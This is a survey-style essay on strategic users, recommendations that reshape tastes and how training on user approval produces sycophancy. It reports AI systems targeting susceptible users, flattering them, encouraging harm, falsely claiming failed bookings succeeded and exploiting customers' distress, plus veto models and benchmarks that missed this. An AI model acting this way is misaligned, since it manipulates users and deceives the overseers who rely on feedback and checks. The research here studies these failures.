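Performative power also limits how much an operator can gain by steering people instead of learning what they are like. If $\theta^*$ is the best model for the current data, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under some regularity conditions,

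$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta^*) - \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{PO}) \le \xi P,$$

where $\xi$ depends on how sharply the loss reacts to a change in the data. A firm with no performative power can only learn. In a simple model that the survey reviews, the ability to personalize predictions increases a firm's power, while competition reduces it, and two firms offering identical services have none.

This bound counts any movement in the data, so a firm's power may come largely from strategic users who keep adjusting their clicks. The bound is also an average, so moving 2% of users by a full unit gives the same figure as moving everyone by 0.02, although the two situations raise very different concerns.

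### Choosing what to show

A system can leave a user badly off without lying or changing their tastes. *Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) reverses the roles in strategic classification. The user first chooses a rule for which items to accept, and the system responds by choosing which facts about each item to show. The facts must be true, and the system can show only a limited number of them. The user wants to accept the items worth having, while the system's objective is to get the user to accept as many as possible.

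A version of their hotel example shows how serious this problem can be. A traveller wants a sea view but won't stay next to a building site. Of the hotels on a booking site, 90% have a sea view and a building site next door, 5% have only the sea view, and 5% have only the building site. The booking site shows one photo per hotel.

Nair and colleagues' naive user assumes the photo shows everything about a hotel, and so books whenever it shows the sea. The site therefore shows the sea for every hotel that has a view of it. The user correctly rejects the 5% of hotels with only a building site and books the 5% with only a sea view, but wrongly books the other 90%, which have both. In general, if a share $1-\varepsilon$ of hotels has both features and the rest are split equally between the two other types, the naive user decides correctly only $\varepsilon$ of the time, and $\varepsilon$ can be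 arbitrarily close to zero.

An "agnostic" user ignores the photos and uses the outcomes of past stays to decide whether to accept every hotel or reject every hotel. With enough data, this user learns to book nothing and is right 95% of the time, or $1-\varepsilon/2$ in general. A strategic user, who works out how the site will respond to each possible rule, can do no better here, because a photo of the sea fits the good hotels and most of the bad ones.

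The comparison is evidence against a simple link between foresight and safety. The agnostic traveller anticipates the site's behaviour no better than the naive one does, but is protected by a record of outcomes. Nair and colleagues also prove that the naive rule is the best possible one if the system chooses its facts to help the user decide correctly, so trusting the photos harms the traveller only when the site's goal differs from theirs.

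Strategic users do better when they can demand to see a particular combination of features. If a traveller wants a hotel with both a balcony and a sea view, and the site can show two photos, the traveller can refuse to book unless the photos show both. Someone who also insists on a lift would need a third photo. If judging an item requires seeing more features together than the system can show, even the best rule will make some mistakes, provided every kind of item can turn up. Nair and colleagues point out that this leaves users with eclectic tastes more exposed. But letting the site choose to show fewer photos hurts only naive users, because strategic users can already ignore any hotel with too few.

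These results describe what a system could do to users who follow fixed rules, and the hotels in the example are a worst case. They are the clearest theoretical support for the claim about non-strategic users, but only for people who take what they see at face value.

### Recommendations that change tastes

The booking site leaves the traveller's preferences alone. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study what happens when consuming something changes how much a person likes it. They represent the user's tastes at time $t$ by a vector $p_t$ of length 1 and each item by another such vector $q$. The user's rating of the item is $p_t \cdot q$, which runs from −1 to 1. After the system recommends item $q_t$, the tastes become

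$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t\cdot q_t)\,q_t,$$

rescaled to length 1, where $\eta$ sets how impressionable the user is. A liked item pulls the user's tastes towards it, and a disliked one pushes them away.

If the system recommends the same item every time, the tangent of the angle between the user's tastes and the item shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta$ at each step. With $\eta=0.1$, a listener who first rates a song style at 0.2 rates it at 0.47 after ten recommendations, 0.81 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. By then, the cosine similarity between the listener's new and original tastes is 0.46.

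In Dean and Morgenstern's model, any item that a user likes even slightly will earn nearly perfect ratings if the system repeats it often enough. They prove that the total shortfall in ratings stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs, and they describe maximizing ratings as an almost trivial goal. It is therefore hard to tell from high ratings whether the system matched the user's original tastes or changed them. When many users share a few items, users whose tastes are near an item converge on it, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

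Varying the recommendations can prevent this. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally, and the system can recommend two songs, one leaning towards jazz and the other towards folk. Repeating either song shifts the listener's tastes towards it, but choosing between them at random keeps those tastes close to the middle, provided the songs are similar enough and the listener becomes less impressionable over time. If the songs are pure jazz and pure folk, which have nothing in common in this model, nothing draws the listener's tastes back to the middle, and where they end up depends on chance. Dean and Morgenstern prove a general version of this result for a sufficiently rich set of items. The system has to know the user's original tastes, or infer them from early reactions that its own recommendations are already changing.

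This model doesn't include strategic users, so its implications for them are a matter of argument. A listener who withholds likes to stop one genre from taking over their feed also limits how far that genre can pull their tastes. But in the signalling model of Haupt and colleagues, members of a minority exaggerate their favourite category so that the platform will recognize them. If tastes follow consumption, their feeds narrow and then their tastes do too. Users can also predict what a platform will recommend more easily than they can predict how those recommendations will change them.

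### When flattery pays

An optimizer has a reason to treat susceptible users differently when flattery raises their approval but lowers other users' approval. Suppose a chatbot can answer requests for advice candidly or flatteringly. The candid answer earns approval from 60% of users in both groups, while the flattering one earns it from 90% of susceptible users and 20% of everyone else.

If a share $s$ of users is susceptible and the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, flattery gives an average approval of $0.9s + 0.2(1-s)$, which exceeds 0.6 only when $s$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the chatbot can tell users apart, it gets the most approval by flattering only the susceptible ones, however few there are, which gives an average of $0.6 + 0.3s$. When 2% of users are susceptible, this raises average approval from 0.600 to 0.606.

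An operator is unlikely to notice such a small difference. A standard comparison would need about 100,000 ratings of each chatbot to detect it reliably, and the difference would then appear as an improvement.

The training penalty for departing from the starting model doesn't protect a small group, because the best policy for a prompt doesn't depend on how common that prompt is. Suppose the starting model flatters 1% of the time and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.05. The best policy then flatters susceptible users it can recognize 80% of the time and almost never flatters anyone else, whether 2% of users are susceptible or half are. A smaller group only means that training has fewer examples to learn from.

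A real chatbot has to guess who is susceptible from cues in the conversation. It gains by flattering a user only if the chance that the user is susceptible, given the cues, is above 57%. The rarer susceptible users are, the stronger the cue has to be:

| Susceptible share | Best single policy | Its average approval | Approval if the policy can tell users apart | How many times as common the cue must be among susceptible users |
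|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Candid | 0.600 | 0.606 | 65 |
| 20% | Candid | 0.600 | 0.660 | 5.3 |
| 50% | Candid | 0.600 | 0.750 | 1.3 |
| 70% | Flattering | 0.690 | 0.810 | No cue needed |

The bottom row also shows a different kind of harm. A chatbot that flatters everyone makes many users who dislike flattery worse off too, and their feedback shows their disapproval. When it flatters only users who enjoy it, nobody's feedback shows a problem.

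### The 2024 experiments on targeting

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce such a policy in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They wrote prompts for four settings and had other language models play the users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. The results are now historical.

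In each round, the chatbot held conversations with the simulated users, who rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the chatbot on both sets using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from good and bad examples without needing pairs of answers to the same prompt. They used the updated chatbot in the next round.

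"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" calls users "gameable" if harmful means can win their positive feedback. When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. A therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use in users who wanted encouragement. A booking assistant whose tool always failed learned to claim that bookings had gone through, because users couldn't see the error. In the other two settings, chatbots left out the risks of harmful choices that users were considering and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, showed similar changes.

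Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable and non-gameable users in the therapy setting. Notes from earlier conversations described gameable users as, for example, gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

Telling the chatbot which users are gullible makes them easy to target, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one version, the notes gave only each user's preference for red or blue, and the gameable users were the ones who preferred red. The chatbot learned to target these users faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations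 with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The result with identical openings suggests a limit on the finding about 2% of users. If 2% of users were gameable and the chatbot identified them no better than it did with identical openings, only about 7% of the people it singled out would be gameable. At the approval rates in the flattery example, targeting that group wouldn't increase overall approval. The 2% experiment therefore shows that being rare doesn't protect gameable users who are easy to recognize. It doesn't show whether real conversations contain cues that clear, although longer histories and stored memories would provide more of them.

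Standard tests didn't detect the change. On two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. The benchmark questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour during training:

- They mixed in standard safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples. The therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful but looked safer on the benchmarks.
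- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere. The booking assistant stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, for example by warning them about the weather.

Vetoing removed most of the clearly harmful therapy and political conversations, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and action-advice settings, the veto model often missed subtle nudging even when researchers had told it what to look for.

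Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge. Because they simulated their users, their results can't show how often it would emerge with real ones. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. The results do show that ordinary training on approval can produce a targeted policy without anyone asking for one.

### What later work confirmed and changed

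The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed part of this result in practice. OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the other signals were positive. Its release process included no test for sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

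The incident confirmed that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery and that ordinary checks can miss it, but it didn't confirm targeting. The flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days, whereas a model that flattered 2% of its users might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI said that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they increased it broadly.

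Meta's experiment with heart reactions had a similar problem with filtering. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because people rarely send hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Filtering these examples from the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward. The chatbot's helpfulness scores fell further as the researchers put more weight on hearts.

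More recent models can also target people when a business tells them to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations, each with two options. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then gave the model a hidden instruction to promote the other. Some customers mentioned a vulnerability, such as being very short of money, while matched customers said the opposite.

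Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal, and twelve used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. Across the nine open models, the rate of such exploitation was 6.7 percentage points higher for distressed customers than for matched customers, and 10.4 points higher for customers under financial strain. For the newest Gemini model, the differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited financial strain less than the opposite condition, which suggests that developers can prevent this behaviour.

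The experiment shows that current models can use a disclosed vulnerability to influence a customer, which is the ability a targeted policy would need. But these models were following an instruction, and the researchers didn't train them on customers' approval, so it remains open whether training on feedback would lead them to do this unprompted.

Jiang and colleagues also tested ways to detect exploitation. Language models that judged replies without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% when given only the reply, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. The weakness that Williams and colleagues found in their veto model in 2024 therefore remains.

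The studies discussed so far measure what models do. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment on how people are affected, in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful, so an operator watching only the ratings would not have noticed a problem. *When LLMs Manipulate* found that some effects of manipulative answers persisted a week later, and that people who encountered them repeatedly recovered less.

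### Whether susceptible users are the non-strategic ones

Williams and colleagues' gameable users are susceptible, but nothing in the experiments makes them non-strategic. The claim that influence falls hardest on non-strategic users needs a further step. Let $a$ be the share of non-strategic users who are susceptible and $b$ the share of strategic users who are. If a targeted policy costs every susceptible user an amount $h$ and leaves everyone else alone, the difference between the two groups' average influence is

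$$(a-b)\,h,$$

so the claim holds only if $a$ is larger than $b$.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 700 are non-strategic and 100 are susceptible. If susceptibility is unrelated to whether a user is strategic, 70 of the susceptible users are non-strategic and 30 are strategic, and the average influence is the same in both groups. If 91 are non-strategic and 9 are strategic, the average influence is more than four times as high among non-strategic users. The system flatters 100 people in either case, so the operator couldn't distinguish the two cases from its overall figures.

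Strategic users are likely to be somewhat harder for an optimizer to influence. A strategic user who enjoys flattery but doesn't want more of it can withhold approval. In the flattery example, withholding a third of their thumbs-ups would lower their approval of flattery from 90% to 60%, and the chatbot would gain nothing by flattering them. A non-strategic user has no reason to do this. Williams and colleagues also list short-sightedness among the causes of gameable feedback, since people may approve of advice before its harms appear. Someone who thinks ahead about how a thumbs-up will affect a chatbot's training may also think ahead about the later effects of its advice.

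However, withholding approval works only if the user recognizes the flattery. Even someone who manages their feedback carefully has no reason to discourage compliments they think are deserved. Other weaknesses affect everyone, since the simulated customers whose bookings failed couldn't see the error, and a strategic customer wouldn't have either. Williams and colleagues even count some strategic behaviour as a cause of gameable feedback, because malicious users may reward harmful answers on purpose.

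Strategic users with false beliefs about the system can make themselves easier to influence. For example, a susceptible writer might value a chatbot's criticism but want it in a gentler tone. Believing that a thumbs-down affects only the tone, the writer withholds approval from half the candid answers they would otherwise have approved. Their approval of candid answers falls from 60% to 30%, while their approval of flattery stays at 90%. Flattering this writer now raises the chatbot's approval rate by 60 percentage points, compared with 30 for a non-strategic writer with the same tastes, and the writer loses the criticism altogether.

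People who try to train a system also give it more information about themselves. In the music-player experiment, they did this by rating more songs. If chatbot users do the same, a chatbot that learns about individuals will have more evidence about its strategic users, including what wins them over.

A result from Jiang and colleagues suggests that unsophisticated users are not always the easiest targets. Across the open models, customers who said they didn't really understand "how these things work" faced slightly less exploitation than customers who said they did, by 3.4 percentage points. Having nobody to talk to made no clear difference. The customers were describing their knowledge of the decision, such as an insurance choice, and may have understood the assistant better or worse than that. The result therefore doesn't measure strategic behaviour, but it does show that one kind of vulnerability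 can't be used as a proxy for another.

Susceptibility may also vary within the same person. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) concludes that vulnerability to manipulative answers depends on context and isn't necessarily a fixed trait, and that appeals to authority and emotion have the strongest effects. Strategic behaviour varies too, so the two could be linked within a person even if they are unrelated across people. Someone who asks a chatbot for help late at night, anxious and in a hurry, is probably easier to influence than usual and is also unlikely to be thinking about how a thumbs-up will affect the chatbot's training.

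None of these studies measured both traits in the same people. A study could do so by adapting the music-player experiment. Researchers would sometimes tell participants that their ratings will shape a chatbot's later answers and sometimes that they won't, and record how much each person's ratings differ between the two conditions. They would separately measure how often each person approves of flattering advice that leads to worse decisions. Each participant would need many sessions for the researchers to identify which individuals were strategic. If the people whose ratings hardly change are also the ones flattery misleads most, then $a$ is larger than $b$, and a system that targets susceptible users will affect non-strategic users more.

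## How far feedback from non-strategic users can be trusted

Strategic users can distort the data a system learns from, so an operator who could identify them might discard their ratings and train on everyone else's. Non-strategic users' ratings are usually taken to show what they prefer, because these users have no motive to misreport. School districts reason similarly under deferred acceptance, where no family gains by misranking schools, but families have usually formed a view of the schools before the district asks for it. A chatbot user forms a view of an answer while talking to the system that the feedback will train, so the system may influence the feedback.

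It helps to split a report into parts. With $v$ for the value of an output to the user on reflection,

$$\text{report} = v + (\text{judgment} - v) + (\text{report} - \text{judgment}).$$

Users with no motive to misreport won't distort their feedback strategically, but other errors can remain. If the system has changed a user's judgment, the user's sincere feedback will reflect the changed judgment.

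### When dropping strategic users gives the wrong sign

Suppose that all of a chatbot's users would, on reflection, value a candid answer 0.2 above a flattering one on the Bradley–Terry scale. The 30% who are strategic exaggerate this to +1.0 because they want the chatbot to be more candid. The other 70% have grown used to praise after months of flattering answers, and they honestly report −0.4. The pooled average is

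$$0.3(1.0) + 0.7(-0.4) = +0.02,$$

which is too low but has the right sign. If the operator drops the strategic users, the average falls to −0.4, and the chatbot learns that people prefer flattery.

Now suppose the chatbot hasn't influenced anyone. The non-strategic users report +0.2, while the strategic users report −1.0 because they fear the chatbot will become harsh. The pooled average is −0.16, and dropping the strategic users gives the true value of +0.2.

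| | Strategic users (30%) | Non-strategic users (70%) | Everyone | Without strategic users | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery has changed non-strategic users | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.02 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Nobody has changed | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.16 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Whether the training data includes the strategic users has a large effect on what the chatbot does. If it starts out giving candid and flattering answers equally often, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5, training on the true values would make it candid 60% of the time. In the first row of the table, training on everyone gives 51%, and training without the strategic users gives 31%.

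More generally, let $s$ be the average error in strategic users' reports, $c$ the average error in non-strategic users' reports, and $p$ the strategic share. The pooled error is $ps + (1-p)c$, and dropping the strategic users leaves an error of $c$. If both groups err in the same direction, dropping strategic users helps whenever their error is the larger one. If the groups err in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel, and dropping the strategic users helps only when

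$$|s| > \frac{2-p}{p}\,|c|.$$

If 30% of users are strategic, their error would have to be more than 5.7 times as large as that of the non-strategic users. When flattery has changed the non-strategic users, the strategic users' error is only 1.3 times as large as theirs.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $s$ and $c$ in a real population. In both cases the two groups disagree about candour, and an operator who knows which users are strategic still can't tell from the ratings which group is closer to the truth.

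### Why agreement and consistency checks miss the problem

Operators often check feedback quality by testing whether raters agree with one another, whether the same person gives the same answer twice, and whether the reward model predicts ratings it wasn't trained on. Each check compares feedback with more feedback, so an error that most raters share will pass.

Months of flattery can make feedback from non-strategic users slightly more consistent and easier to predict, even as it shifts towards the wrong answer. In the example, these users choose the candid answer 55% of the time before the flattery and 40% afterwards. Two randomly chosen users agree 50.5% of the time before and 51.9% after. A reward model that always predicts the more popular answer is right 55% of the time before and 60% after.

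Something similar may have happened with the GPT-4o update in April 2025. The small user trial that reassured OpenAI measured people's immediate reactions to answers, as did the thumbs ratings used in training. If users approve of flattery, it will raise both measures. The expert testers who had doubts were judging how the model behaved rather than whether they enjoyed its answers.

Raters can also share an error that has nothing to do with flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that paid raters' choices may depend on their state while they work, including their mood and attention. If a rater in state $s$ gives answer $y$ a score of $r(y\mid s)$, the reward model learns from the average over states,

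$$\bar p(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(y\mid s) - r(y'\mid s)\big)\big].$$

Suppose rested raters choose the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, 56% of all labels will favor the soothing answer, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't change that percentage.

Shared conditions also make the data less precise than they look. If the errors of 1,000 raters have a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, their average is about as precise as that of 20 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree doesn't reveal this, because raters under the same conditions tend to agree.

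Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and an audit plan, but haven't yet shown that it happens. Most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from labelling harmful content. Strain could affect preference data if the people who label harmful content also compare answers, or if the answers being compared are themselves distressing. Preference datasets rarely record how long someone had been working or what they had just read, so researchers usually can't test the hypothesis on existing data.

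A model that does well on a pilot group may still do worse in the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what an operator can infer about a population from a sample when predictions change the sample, the population or both. In one of their examples, a navigation company tries out a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. They prove limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than the sample suggests. These limits have to cover a worst case in which the sample changes to fulfil the model's predictions while the population changes to defeat them.

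The worst case for a chatbot might begin with a reward model that predicts 70% of users will approve of a flattering answer. Approval among pilot users starts at 60% and rises to 70% as they get used to flattery, so the prediction looks exactly right. Then the company releases the chatbot to everyone, the public tires of the same compliments, and approval falls to 40%.

The guarantee also weakens as more people respond to the predictions, so an operator can learn less about people when its system changes them more. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records, where a prediction of long unemployment can get a job seeker into a training programme, making the prediction less accurate. Their results hold whether people respond strategically or the system changes their circumstances. But the bounds describe what could happen, and they don't show that feedback from pilot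 groups is usually misleading.

### Changing a stated preference without changing a taste

What a person reports can change even when the system hasn't altered what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) set out to cause such changes. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, where each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

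People can judge such clips in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned or judge how good the decisions were, which the researchers measure by regret (the points lost by not making the best possible moves). Suppose the vehicle starts four moves from the goal. In clip A it drives two moves away and collects two coins, and in clip B it drives two moves towards the goal.

| | Points in the clip | Best total if the vehicle then drives to the goal | Regret |
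|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0 | 44 | 2 |
| Clip B | −2 | 46 | 0 |

Suppose two people both want the vehicle to earn as many points as possible, but one counts points and the other judges decisions. Under the standard logistic model, the first prefers A 88% of the time and the second prefers it 12% of the time. An operator who assumes the wrong way of judging will learn the wrong reward, even from sincere answers.

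The researchers tried showing participants the relevant totals, training them to judge in a particular way, and changing only the wording of the question. Each method significantly shifted stated preferences towards at least one of the intended ways of judging. Showing the totals and training people worked best, while rewording the question worked only in some settings. In a follow-up where people had to apply their training in a new domain, the training for one of the ways of judging did not carry over, possibly because the task was too tiring.

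People's feedback also depends on what they believe the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −90 if the car falls, and the safe road is worth 5. Someone who thinks the car falls 1% of the time values the cliff road at 9 and prefers it. Someone who thinks it falls 10% of the time values the cliff road at 0 and prefers the safe one. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about what an agent could do significantly changed their preferences.

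A chatbot could have the same effect by sounding more capable than it is. A user who overestimates it might approve of a bold plan that the chatbot can't carry out, even though the user still wants the same things and reports them honestly.

Both sets of researchers set out to improve feedback and shifted it with fairly simple methods. However, they studied vehicles and other agents making sequences of decisions, and the effects on ratings of chatbot answers may be larger or smaller. Their participants may also have been strategic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who knew they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Paid raters may therefore be more strategic than operators assume.

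### How training amplifies a bias in sincere feedback

A small bias in raters' judgments can become a large one in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, where $r$ is the learned reward, and let $m_0$ be the same average over its correcting answers. Their result implies that ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by

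$$\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.4 higher than every correcting one. Training raises the rate of agreement to 36% with $\beta=0.5$ and to 93% with $\beta=0.1$. If the starting model never agrees with a particular mistake, the odds that it will agree stay at zero after training.

Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh a low average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 2. Correcting answers score much higher on average, and light training, with $\beta=1$, reduces agreement from 20% to 13%. Heavier training, with $\beta=0.2$, increases agreement to 79%, because the model learns to give the charming answer. An operator who saw the first result could easily expect more training to reduce agreement further.

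When training is light, the direction of the change depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. Raters can therefore favour the agreeing answer in most pairs without giving it the higher average reward. For example, if they favour it 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 95 to 5 in the tenth, correcting answers still get the higher average reward.

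Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user, whether the user supports a policy or opposes it. Balancing the dataset between supporters and opponents won't remove this bias, because the reward model can learn from both groups that agreement is good.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then generated several answers to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts as the number of candidates grew. It fell on the prompts where corrections had the higher average score, so stronger optimization improved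 the answers to most prompts.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. A rater who shares a mistaken belief in the prompt is more likely to approve of an answer that endorses it, and the person who wrote the prompt usually shares it. Nobody has tested this directly, but thumbs ratings in consumer chatbots come from the person who wrote the prompt. Paid raters who judge strangers' conversations would at least have different misconceptions from the prompt writers.

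The same mathematics applies to the broader claim that optimizing on non-strategic feedback widens the gap between the learned reward $\hat r$ and the value on reflection $v$. Shapira and colleagues' theorem holds for any bounded property of an answer, so the property can be the reward's error, $g = \hat r - v$. Under light training, the average error grows if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,\hat r) = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Cov}(g,v) > 0,$$

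where the variance and covariances are over the starting model's answers. If the errors are unrelated to the true value, the last covariance is zero and the gap widens whenever there are any errors at all. It can narrow if the reward understates how much better the good answers are, for example if $\hat r$ is always half of $v$.

So the claim holds under fairly general conditions, but it isn't specific to non-strategic users, because random mistakes by strategic users would widen the gap in the same way. Those mistakes average out as more people rate each answer, but a bias that the system has given to most of its users does not.

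In the example where flattery has changed the non-strategic users, training on their feedback alone raises the average learned reward by 0.076 but lowers the average true value by 0.038. An operator who tracks only the learned reward would wrongly conclude that the system is steadily improving.

### What users approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this gap in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentic or their actions less in line with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so they mainly measured a conversation's potential for these effects, which is present when, for example, Claude confirms a conspiracy theory or writes a whole break-up message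 for a user to send.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models screened and classified them, and in a validation set, more than 95% of the classifications were within one severity level of a human label. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships, where about 8% had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

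The weekly sample shows how common the patterns are. The evidence on whether users liked them comes from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. Because the baseline is nearly 80%, the rate for those conversations can exceed it by at most about 20 percentage points.

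When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings fell well below the baseline if users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, or to have adopted value judgments that weren't their own. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. But ratings stayed above the baseline when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of those users kept believing them.

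The people with false beliefs are the closest real-world match to the example of users changed by flattery. They appear to have rated the conversation sincerely, but with judgment that the conversation had helped to distort. The low ratings from people with regrets are weaker evidence, because the classifier often identified these people by their expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it poorly.

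Sharma and colleagues rightly avoid drawing causal conclusions from the ratings. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic notes that rating one shares its full text with the company. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with both ordinary and highly personal conversations, but dissatisfied users are half as likely as satisfied users to rate the personal ones because they don't want to share them. The approval rate for personal conversations would then be 89%, even though only 80% of users were satisfied with them.

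Timing could also explain part of the difference. Monthly approval rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the same period. If these conversations were three times as common from May 2025 onwards as before, their approval rate would be about 1.4 percentage points above the overall baseline even if users rated them the same as other conversations in the same month. The researchers found a consistent pattern across subject areas, so a difference in topics is less likely to explain the result.

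They also had no record of how the same user would have rated a different answer, and they didn't separate strategic users from non-strategic ones. The averages could hide small groups with very different reactions, like the 2% of simulated users whom a chatbot learned to target in the 2024 experiment.

Controlled experiments deal with some of these problems. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than responses from a non-sycophantic model, and expressed more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. According to Sharma and colleagues, the same work found that sycophantic responses made people less willing to repair their personal conflicts. The findings show that people can rate an answer highly while it influences them in a way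 that may not serve them. They don't show that exposure to flattery makes people prefer flattery later, which is the effect assumed in the constructed example.

High approval in raw feedback doesn't always carry over to training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. The reward model hadn't learned a strong preference for them, but using it to select answers didn't protect users from them.

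### The case for sincere feedback

Users also know things that no other check will reveal. A person who runs a piece of code finds out whether it works, and someone who asked about one city knows if the answer describes a different one. Users who report such faults usually want a better answer and have no reason to lie about what went wrong.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such comments help. They had language models revise faulty answers with and without the feedback, and another model checked whether each revision fixed the fault. In one set of answers, the researchers planted the faults and simulated the feedback. For example, they changed a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The other set came from real conversations in which users had complained.

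They then had a strong language model judge which revision was better, with ties allowed. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the other didn't, so the judge should always have picked the revision with feedback.

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
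| Planted faults, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped every time, but the model judge often failed to detect the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model judged answers less accurately on questions where it couldn't fix the fault without help. An operator who replaced users with a model judge would therefore lose information on some of the questions where the model most needs it.

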